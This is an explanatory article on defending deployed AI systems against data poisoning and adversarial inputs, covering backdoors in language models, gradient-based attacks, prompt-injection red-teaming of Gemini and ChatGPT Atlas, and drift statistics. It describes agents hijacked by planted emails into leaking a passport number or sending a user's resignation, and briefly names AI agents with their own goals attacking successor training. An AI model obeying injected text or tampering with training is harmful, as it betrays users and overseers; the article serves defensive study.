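# Adversarial testing and monitoring for poisoned training data in deployed AI systems

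## What are these controls, and what do they protect against?

Adversarial testing and monitoring for data poisoning are two security controls for artificial intelligence (AI) systems in everyday use. In adversarial testing, an organisation attacks its own model with inputs designed to make it fail and measures how often the attacks work. Monitoring for poisoning means checking a model's training data, the software and staff that handle this data, and the finished model for signs of deliberate tampering. Spam filters, fraud detectors, malware filters and chatbots all need these controls because some people who send them inputs benefit when the model gets those inputs wrong.

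### From training to retraining

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Usually each example has a label that gives the right answer, such as whether a file is malicious or harmless. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. During training, the developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They then test the model on labelled examples that they held back from training. If it scores well enough, they deploy it to judge new, unlabelled inputs.

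Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through more stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection, such as sample conversations that show how an assistant should reply. Developers often then use human ratings of the model's answers to adjust it further. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, notes that different organisations often carry out these stages. A company that deploys an assistant may therefore never have seen most of the data it was trained on.

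Two imaginary systems serve as examples. An antivirus company runs a malware filter that classifies files as malicious or harmless, and retrains it every week on files from customers and strangers. A software company runs an assistant that it built on another developer's language model, and fine-tunes it every few months on conversations with its users. The filter has one narrow task with a right answer for every file, whereas the assistant writes free text, and the closest thing to a label is often a user's "thumbs up".

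Both companies retrain because of drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Malware drifts quickly because its writers keep changing it to add functions and escape detection. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) ran 400 experiments with four kinds of classifier. They left some models alone, retrained others at regular intervals, and retrained the rest only when a statistical alarm signalled drift. Retraining on the alarm was much more accurate than not retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining on a regular schedule. An operator who doesn't retrain a malware filter will therefore miss more malware, but retraining lets in fresh data from outside, some of which may come from the malware's writers.

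### Where an attacker can act, and who might

After deployment, an attacker can manipulate the model's inputs. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. A malware author might pad or rearrange a malicious program until it passes the filter but still does its damage. Against the assistant, the hostile input is usually a prompt worded to get around the developer's restrictions. Both attacks exploit an existing weakness in the model without changing the model itself.

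In data poisoning, an attacker adds, changes or removes training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The altered behaviour then reaches everyone who uses the model. Controlling the labels helps the attacker but is not essential, and poisoning without that control is called clean-label poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues give malware as the standard case: attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, which collect and share suspicious software, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels.

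Outsiders can reach the malware filter by sending it files. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident in which attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform to make the VirusTotal service misclassify the family. An insider, meaning a person with legitimate access to the data, code or model, has more direct ways to reach the filter. At the antivirus company, this could be an analyst who corrects labels, an engineer who maintains the training code, or a contractor with access to the file store.

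For the assistant, the outsiders include its own users. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how attackers could prompt a model to give undesirable answers, then rate those answers "thumbs up" to influence later versions without entering the company's systems. People who publish text on the web can poison the underlying model's pre-training data, and the supplier of that model could deliver it already compromised. Insiders could edit the fine-tuning conversations or swap the finished model for a tampered copy just before release.

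Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers of the most advanced AI systems and insiders as moderately likely. They rank criminals low because criminals have easier ways to make money. They also list AI agents with their own goals as possible attackers, since such agents increasingly work inside the companies that train their successors. The low ranking of criminals does not apply to the malware filter, because ransomware gangs make their money by getting past it.

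### What poisoning is for

Some attackers want to make a model perform so badly overall that its owner switches it off. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes email filter useless. The attack used spam filled with words from legitimate mail, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail.

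Other attackers want a targeted error, meaning a wrong answer on one input or a small group of inputs while the system handles everything else correctly. Nelson and colleagues used a focused attack on the same filter to stop victims from receiving specific emails. A company bidding for a contract could use this attack to send a rival's offer to the spam folder.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, pattern or situation. In the first demonstration on modern image classifiers, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of backdoor detection, describes backdoors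 in language models in the same way. If the input contains the trigger, the model draws its output from a distribution that the attacker trained into it, and otherwise from its normal one. The attacker must both poison the training data and supply the trigger, so checks on data and tests with hostile inputs are both relevant.

An ordinary accuracy test can reveal general degradation, but it will usually miss a targeted error or a backdoor. Suppose the antivirus company tests each new filter on 10,000 held-back files and normally gets 99% right. General degradation might lower the score to 90%, which means 900 extra mistakes, and the engineers would notice at once. A targeted error on a single file lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points if that file happens to be in the test set, and not at all otherwise. A backdoor also leaves the score unchanged, because the attacker has chosen a trigger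 that ordinary files, including these 10,000, don't contain.

Vassilev and colleagues find that standard performance metrics usually reveal general degradation, but that targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against". Similarly, Banerjee and Aarne write that capability benchmarks expose sabotage in language models fairly easily, while a backdoor can stay dormant throughout the evaluation.

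### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Accuracy is also a poor guide because bad items are rare. Two other measures are more useful. The detection rate is the share of bad items that a check catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags.

Suppose the malware filter scans 100,000 files in a week, of which 1,000 are malicious, and has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 950 malicious files and misses 50. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless files, so slightly more than half of its warnings are wrong. If the malware then drifts until the detection rate falls to 90%, the number of missed files doubles to 100, but overall accuracy falls only from 98.96% to 98.91%. Berruz Chungata and colleagues note that a single missed file can bring down machines or hold data to ransom, and that even a fairly small false alarm rate leads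 users to ignore warnings.

The same two rates apply to a search for poisoned training data, where a false alarm means throwing away a good example. Adversarial testing uses a different measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. If testers disguise 200 known malicious files and 30 get past the filter, the rate is 15%.

When a model's performance metrics worsen, the operator has to decide whether the cause is drift or an attack. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and other American and allied agencies, suggests that gradual change is more likely to be drift and that abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. This rule of thumb is a sensible first guess against a careless attacker, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence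 and designs the attack around it, would make the change gradually.

### Barreno and colleagues, 2006

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) raised that objection early in the field's history, warning that gradual attacks on a continuously retrained model may be difficult to detect. The paper focused on network intrusion detectors and spam filters. It classified attacks in three ways that researchers still use: whether the attack alters training or only probes the finished model, whether it targets particular inputs or seeks any failure, and whether it lets bad items through or makes the system unusable.

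They also worked out how much an attacker can gain by being patient. In their model, the detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and raises an alarm at any point outside it. As a precaution, it retrains only on new points that it has already accepted as normal. The attacker wants it to accept a point far outside the sphere, and so places data on the sphere's edge nearest that point. Retraining moves the centre, and so the whole sphere, towards that point, and the attacker repeats the process.

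In the simplest version, the attacker supplies all the data. For this case, Barreno and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 27 points to move the centre by three radii over four rounds of training, but only about ten points over ten rounds. Legitimate data makes the job harder. If there are N honest points at the start, a shift of D radii needs at least N × (e^D − 1) attack points, where e is about 2.718. With 1,000 honest points, that is about 1,700 attack points for one radius and 6,400 for two. The calculation still assumes that the attacker supplies every point that arrives after the start, which few real attackers could manage, and the detector is deliberately naive. But the same mechanism applies to the weekly malware filter, which can move a long way in small steps even if it accepts only normal-looking data.

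Barreno and colleagues proposed several defences, including a special test set of known intrusions, variants of those intrusions and random points that resemble them. If a freshly trained model got too many of these wrong, somebody might have tampered with its training. They called their defences speculative, but this one already combines the two controls, since it uses attack-like inputs to look for poisoned data.

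### The chain of controls

Operators use defences at several stages, from collecting the data to using the model. They first check the data, using provenance records, which show where the data came from and what was done to it, and data scans, which repeatedly search the training data for poisoned examples (some practitioners speak of a data-poisoning patrol). Pipeline checks guard the data, code and model against unauthorised changes. One basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its new hash won't match the original. Operators then inspect the trained model, test it with attacks, and monitor it in use.

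| Control | Malware filter | Assistant | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on data | Scan the week's submissions for odd groups of files | Scan conversations and ratings before fine-tuning | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| Checks on the pipeline | Compare file hashes and log every label change | Sign datasets and require two people to approve a release | Poison that arrives by the normal route |
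| Inspection of the model | Look for features that sway verdicts out of proportion | Analyse parameters and internal activity for traces of a backdoor | Backdoors designed around the inspection method |
| Adversarial testing | Disguise known malware and count what passes | Send hostile prompts and count bad replies | Triggers that no tester thinks of trying |
| Monitoring in use | Track warnings, confirmed misses and shifts in the inputs | Log and review outputs, especially before sensitive actions | Slow changes, and harm done before anyone reacts |

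None of these controls is sufficient on its own. A data scan with a detection rate of 99.9%, far better than most checks achieve, would force an attacker to plant a thousand times as much poison, but this may still be feasible because so few poisoned documents can suffice. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that, even with such a scan, the poison would have to make up only 0.00029% of the training text for a very large language model. Their calculation assumes that the scan raises no false alarms, whereas a real one would also discard useful data. They judge every layer of defence for such models, from infrastructure security to monitoring in deployment, to be significantly underdeveloped.

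An operator also has to repeat the chain after release, because a release test applies to only one checkpoint. The malware filter gets a new checkpoint every week, and the assistant gets one after each round of fine-tuning. NSA guidance therefore calls for fresh verification each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and for cleaning the data before every training run.

Attackers have waited until after a system's release to poison it. In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its Twitter conversations, and Microsoft had to take it down in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to retrain its spam filter in their favour. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in these cases and the VirusTotal one, the attackers crafted their poison after the initial release and relied on continuous updates to get it into the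 model. Even a model that never changes would need repeated tests, because its inputs drift and attackers find new methods.

Results from repeated tests are comparable only if the test stays the same. Operators can therefore keep a trusted reference set of verified examples that stay out of training and that nobody can change unnoticed, and test each new version of the model against it. This practice derives from the special test set from 2006. If this week's malware filter misses files in the set that last week's caught, the model must have changed, because the files are the same. But a reference set that never grows slowly becomes less representative of current malware. The antivirus company has to keep adding verified files, and whoever verifies them becomes another insider who could tamper with the set.

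## How is a deployed model tested with adversarial inputs?

A reference set shows whether a new version of a model has become worse at handling known attacks. To learn how the model handles new attacks, the operator has to create them. Testers can use calculus to compute attacks on a classifier such as the malware filter, while people or other models usually create attacks on a language model.

### Computing an adversarial example

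Suppose a malware classifier looks at only three features of a file. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and flags the file if the total is above zero. If the weights are (0.5, −0.4, 0.3) and the bias is −0.1, a malicious file with the features (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) scores 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.23, so the classifier flags it.

If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.2, they can lower the score the most by subtracting 0.2 from every feature with a positive weight and adding 0.2 to every feature with a negative weight. This lowers the score by 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.24. The altered file has the features (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) and a score of −0.01, so it passes as harmless.

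With more features, the attacker can change each one less. If the classifier had 1,200 features and the weights were the same size on average, a change of 0.0005 in each feature would also lower the score by 0.24. A digital photograph contains far more numbers than that, so an attacker can change a classifier's answer without visibly altering the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this explanation for the weakness of neural networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They suspected that the networks were "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation".

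A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, but a gradient can do the same job. The loss, written J, measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient shows whether a tiny increase in each feature would make the answer more wrong or less wrong. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every feature by the same amount in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

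Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and ε is the largest change allowed in any feature. The sign function keeps only the direction of each part of the gradient, not its size. For the three-feature classifier with ε = 0.2, the formula gives the change worked out above. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one network this way, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

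A single large step can miss, because the gradient describes the network only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε. Π denotes projection, which moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Testers often repeat the search from several random starting points. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls this method the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

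Both formulas require access to the model's parameters. The operator has this access and most outsiders don't, so the operator's test can be harsher than a typical real attack. Malware filters are harder to test than image classifiers because changing the wrong byte may break a program, while an image stays valid whichever pixels change. Testers of a malware filter therefore have to alter real files and check that they still run, since the formulas could otherwise produce a set of features that no working program has.

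### Adversarial training and the benchmarks

The usual repair is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) sets it out as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of J(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

The inner problem is to find the most damaging version of each training input, usually by projected gradient descent. The outer problem is to adjust the model's parameters so that it gets these versions right. Training alternates between the two steps because adjusting the parameters changes which inputs do the most damage.

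Researchers have measured the results most thoroughly for image classifiers. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the leaderboard's results for three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

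| Benchmark | Largest change per colour value | Most robust model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack | Average of all listed models, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps out of 255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps out of 255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps out of 255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

Even the most robust ImageNet classifier thus gets almost 38% of attacked images wrong, compared with 21% of unaltered ones. Bunzel also found that adversarially trained models were less accurate on ordinary images than normally trained models of the same or similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. If adversarial training also lowered the malware filter's accuracy on harmless files by 7.6 points, the company would face about 7,500 extra false alarms a week.

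The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that using image-generating models to help train the classifiers improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on all three collections.

Scores also depend on the attack. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 48.4% for one classifier under projected gradient descent but only 42.4% under AutoAttack. A second classifier scored 46.0% and 43.1%, so it ranked below the first under projected gradient descent but above it under AutoAttack. Any robustness score is an upper limit on a model's true robustness, because adding another attack to the test can only lower the score, so *RobustBench* also invites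 outsiders to submit results from attacks designed around a particular model.

### Attacking a language model

Words can't be adjusted by small numerical amounts, so some automated searches swap words or fragments of words and keep the changes that make the unwanted answer more likely. But many successful attacks are ordinary sentences. Companies employ red teams, groups of people who play the attacker, to write them. Increasingly, companies also use a language model as the attacker, which is called automated red teaming.

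Testers must first decide what counts as a successful attack, which depends on the kind of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets around the developer's restrictions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the model will read while working for somebody else. Prompt injections work because current models don't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the text they are asked to process. If the software company lets its assistant read customers' email, anyone who can email those customers can attempt an injection.

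*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models against these attacks. In a typical test, the user's conversation contained an invented passport number, and the user then asked for a summary of the latest email. That email contained text designed to make Gemini send the number to the attacker. A program counted the attack as successful only if Gemini called the email function with the attacker's address and the correct number.

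An attacking model wrote a text, tried it on a batch of conversations, and revised it based on its score. The team used batches because a real attacker would not know what the victim had been discussing, so the text had to work in many different conversations. They then measured the attack success rate on 500 conversations not used in the search. In every scenario, at least one of three search methods found a text that worked more than 70% of the time against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10. The test did not include the additional safeguards around the public version of Gemini 2.0.

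People discovered the first successful attacks on Gemini by hand, but Shi and colleagues found that manual testing could not keep up with new versions or with the random variation in a model's replies.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent can click, type and send messages on a user's behalf. Before committing to an attack, the attacking model could try it in a simulator and read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so the model had an advantage over real attackers. In one successful attack, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office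 reply. Other attacks took tens or even hundreds of steps.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a more powerful automated attacker, GPT-Red. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the system discards failed attacks and develops successful ones further. OpenAI says it used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest training runs of that kind. OpenAI found that its earlier models were "highly vulnerable" to the system, according to The Hacker News (2026), and used it to train GPT-5.6.

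### Running the tests continuously

Operators repeat these tests for as long as the model is in use, and they begin by collecting attacks. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources of attacks for Google's office software: human red teams, automated red teams, outside researchers who are rewarded for reporting weaknesses, and attacks that become public. Google's staff reproduce new attacks, remove duplicates, classify the rest, and assign somebody to deal with each one.

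The operator then reruns the stored attacks on every new version of the model. The antivirus company, for example, could keep every disguised file that has got past its filter and test each weekly checkpoint on all of them. The software company would do the same with hostile prompts, running each one several times because its assistant may answer the same prompt differently each time.

The operator next tests the model with new attacks. Google uses a tool called Simula to generate variants of each attack in its catalogue, so that a defence can't succeed just by recognising the original wording. An automated attacker can also search the latest version of the model from scratch for weaknesses. The operator needs both methods, because variants of old attacks may miss a weakness that retraining has just created.

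The operator should set a release threshold before looking at the results. Neither Google nor OpenAI gives a figure in its account of these programmes. The antivirus company might block a release if more than 5% of newly disguised files get past the filter, or if the new version misses any file from a short list of especially dangerous malware families.

A threshold has to allow for chance. When 30 out of 200 disguised files get through, the 95% margin of error on the 15% rate is about five percentage points either way. A rate of 18% on a different 200 files the following week would be weak evidence that the filter had become worse. Testing both versions of the filter on the same 200 files gives a more precise comparison, since neither version gets an easier set.

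If a version fails, the operator repairs it and tests it again. Some repairs need no retraining. Google can change a central set of rules, for instance to block a pattern of text or make the model ask the user for confirmation. Retraining takes longer but can teach the model to resist a family of attacks. After OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of injections against the Atlas agent, the company trained a new checkpoint on such attacks and released it to all users, along with stronger safeguards around the model.

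The operator must keep some attacks out of this retraining, or the next test will measure only whether the model has memorised the answers. According to Gavish, Google splits its generated attacks into separate training and validation sets, then simulates apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without each new defence. Anthropic reports a similar comparison for its browser extension, in which an automated attacker tried combinations of known techniques against the old and new safeguards.

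Repairs also need testing on harmless inputs, because an assistant could resist every email injection by refusing to read email. Unlike Bunzel's image classifiers, Gemini did not become noticeably worse at ordinary tasks after adversarial training, according to Shi and colleagues. They credit this partly to their training examples, which showed the model ignoring the injected text and completing the user's original request.

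### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Stored attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. Shi and colleagues collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks that they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. The team then let its attacking programs search for new texts against Gemini 2.5 itself, with these results for stealing passport numbers:

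| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search that drops weak attempts | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Attacking model advised by a critic model | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Search using random fragments of text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training lowered the six success rates by about 47 percentage points on average, and the attacks built from random fragments almost stopped working. But one method still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. The team had included the email function in the training examples and deliberately left out the calendar function, so part of the model's resistance may not have carried over to an unfamiliar tool. The team writes that without the new searches, it would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

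They found the same problem with defences that operators add around a model. They tested eight of these on Gemini 2.0 with three search methods, making 24 combinations. In 16 of them, attacks developed against the defence did at least as well as attacks developed without it. In the other eight, the attacks developed without it did better, perhaps because the defence interfered with the search without making the model any safer. An operator therefore needs to test with both kinds of attack.

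Combining defences worked much better against the strongest calendar attack. Adding a warning not to reveal private information cut the attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the same warning. But the warning would also hinder users who want the assistant to share such information with someone they trust, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well against more complicated attacks.

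TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks through chat. However, OpenAI had trained the model against GPT-Red, so the test measured its resistance to an attacker it had already faced in training. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often as the direct attacks.

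Outside attackers provide a more independent test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Participants had to hijack an AI agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once.

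Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), attackers succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Anthropic excludes models that were targets in the competitions from the comparison because participants tailored their attacks to those models, which usually score worse as a result. Fable 5.1 was not a target, so its score measures resistance to attacks that people wrote for other models.

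### What a clean result means

Suppose the antivirus company runs 1,000 independent attacks against its filter and none succeeds. The true attack success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

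If 1,000 attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who sent a million messages would succeed about 3,000 times. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

The calculation works only if the attempts are independent, and a thousand rewordings of one attack are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual rate is lower probably because the model resists some attacks almost every time and often fails against others. Testers therefore learn more from trying a new scenario than from repeating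 an old one.

Sometimes no attack succeeds against a newer model. The Decoder reports that none succeeded against Claude Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%.

The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. VentureBeat (2026) reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. Testing only that environment would have missed the model's vulnerability when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. There, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%.

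### Why hidden triggers escape

Backdoors are an extreme case of the same limitation. If ten thousand attacks on the assistant all failed, the upper bound on the success rate for attacks of that kind would be 0.03%. But if none of those prompts contained the backdoor's trigger, the assistant could still misbehave every time the trigger appeared.

Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If it is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a day would take more than 340,000 years. Shi and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every possible attack even for ordinary prompt injections, where the attacker has planted nothing in the model.

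Automated searches usually do better than random guessing because they build on small improvements. If a new wording makes the model slightly more likely to send the passport number, the search keeps that wording and makes further changes to it. A carefully made backdoor may produce no small improvements to build on, since the model can behave normally until all three words are present. The search also tends to find ordinary weaknesses first, and once it has a successful attack, nothing directs it towards the trigger.

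Even a tester who happened to use the trigger might not notice the backdoor. Automated tests check for particular harms, such as sending private data to an attacker. If the backdoor made the assistant write computer code with a subtle security flaw, the assistant would still pass a test for leaked passport numbers.

Testers are more likely to find a trigger when they have a lead. If a data scan found an odd phrase in many of the fine-tuning conversations, the software company could add the phrase to several hundred prompts and compare the assistant's replies with and without it. Some inspection methods also search a finished model's parameters and internal activity for likely triggers, which testers can then test in the same way.

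## How does monitoring track performance, and what does adversarial testing add?

Adversarial tests measure how a model handles attacks that the testers thought of. Monitoring covers the inputs a model receives in ordinary use, including attacks that nobody expected, but the operator rarely knows at the time which of the model's answers are wrong.

### What an operator can measure

Inputs and outputs are available immediately. The antivirus company can record the type and size of every file, the share of files its filter flags, and the filter's confidence in each verdict. The software company can record the length and language of prompts, how often its assistant refuses a request, and which tools it uses. None of these figures measures error. If the filter normally flags 2% of files and flags 3% this week, malware may have become more common, or the filter may have started flagging harmless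 files.

User reports are closer to a measure of error, but they come from an unrepresentative group. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST review, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. One workshop participant expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy ones to respond. Users also can't report errors they don't notice. For example, a customer will complain about malware that locks their files but may never notice malware that copies them.

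The best evidence of a system's performance is a comparison of its outputs with the correct answers, but those answers are usually the last evidence to become available. The antivirus company may need weeks to establish that a file was malicious, and a bank may learn of a fraudulent payment only when the customer reads a statement. Much of what the assistant writes has no single right answer. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of good labelled data among the main barriers to monitoring, along with the lack of agreed baselines and thresholds.

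An operator can pay analysts to label a random sample sooner. If they label 1,000 files a day and the true error rate is 2%, each day's estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. One day's sample can therefore reveal a large failure, but not a small one.

### Measuring drift in the inputs

Because labels are slow, many operators watch for drift in the inputs. The most common measure in industry is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how often each category occurs in a reference sample and in current data:

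PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of category j in the reference sample, qⱼ is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares are identical. For the malware filter, the calculation might look like this:

| File type | Reference share | Share this week | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 50% | 40% | 0.0223 |
| Programs | 30% | 35% | 0.0077 |
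| Archives | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0412 |

By convention, a population stability index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means action is needed. Ba (2026) argues in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these cut-offs have no statistical justification, because the false alarm rate depends on the number of categories and the sample sizes. Ba instead multiplies the index by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. If nothing has changed, the result follows a chi-squared distribution, so with three categories it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time.

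For two samples of 100 files, the example gives 50 × 0.0412 = 2.06, which could easily be due to chance. For two samples of 1,000 files, it gives 20.6, which is almost certainly not due to chance, although the change would still count as small under the conventional cut-offs. With 100,000 files in each sample, an index of just 0.00012 would be statistically significant. A large operator will therefore find a statistically significant change almost every week and has to decide separately how much change matters.

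The index is also undefined if a category is empty in one of the samples, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. This is a problem for a security monitor, since an attacker may well send a type of file that the reference sample doesn't contain. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids the problem by comparing each sample with the average of the two.

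File size has no natural categories. For measurements like this, operators often use the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

D = the maximum over all x of | F₁(x) − F₂(x) |

F₁(x) is the share of the reference sample at or below the value x, and F₂(x) is the same share for the current sample. If 70% of the reference files but only 55% of this week's files are smaller than one megabyte, the gap at that size is 0.15. D is the largest gap at any size. If nothing has changed, D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) only 5% of the time, where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. NIST's *Kolmogorov Smirnov Two Sample* compares 249 measurements that average about 20 with 79 that average about 30. D is 0.60, well above the threshold of 0.18.

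Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested the population stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on census data over 30 simulated days. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference sample, so every alarm was false. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days for batches of 50 people, on 29 days for batches of 100, and on an average of 1.6 days for batches of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged fewer than 0.5 days with alarms at every batch size.

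Singh then shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years to test the detectors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. A more elaborate detector, maximum mean discrepancy, had few false alarms but detected almost none of the drift.

More tests also produce more false alarms. If a monitor tests 14 independent features every day, each with a 5% false alarm rate, it will raise at least one false alarm on about half of days. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test less sensitive. Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the counts listed for batches of 50 to 200 are the same with and without it.

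Even a real shift does not always make a filter less safe, so *DriftGuard*, a 2026 study of filters for abusive comments, combines general drift statistics with signals from the most harmful kinds of content.

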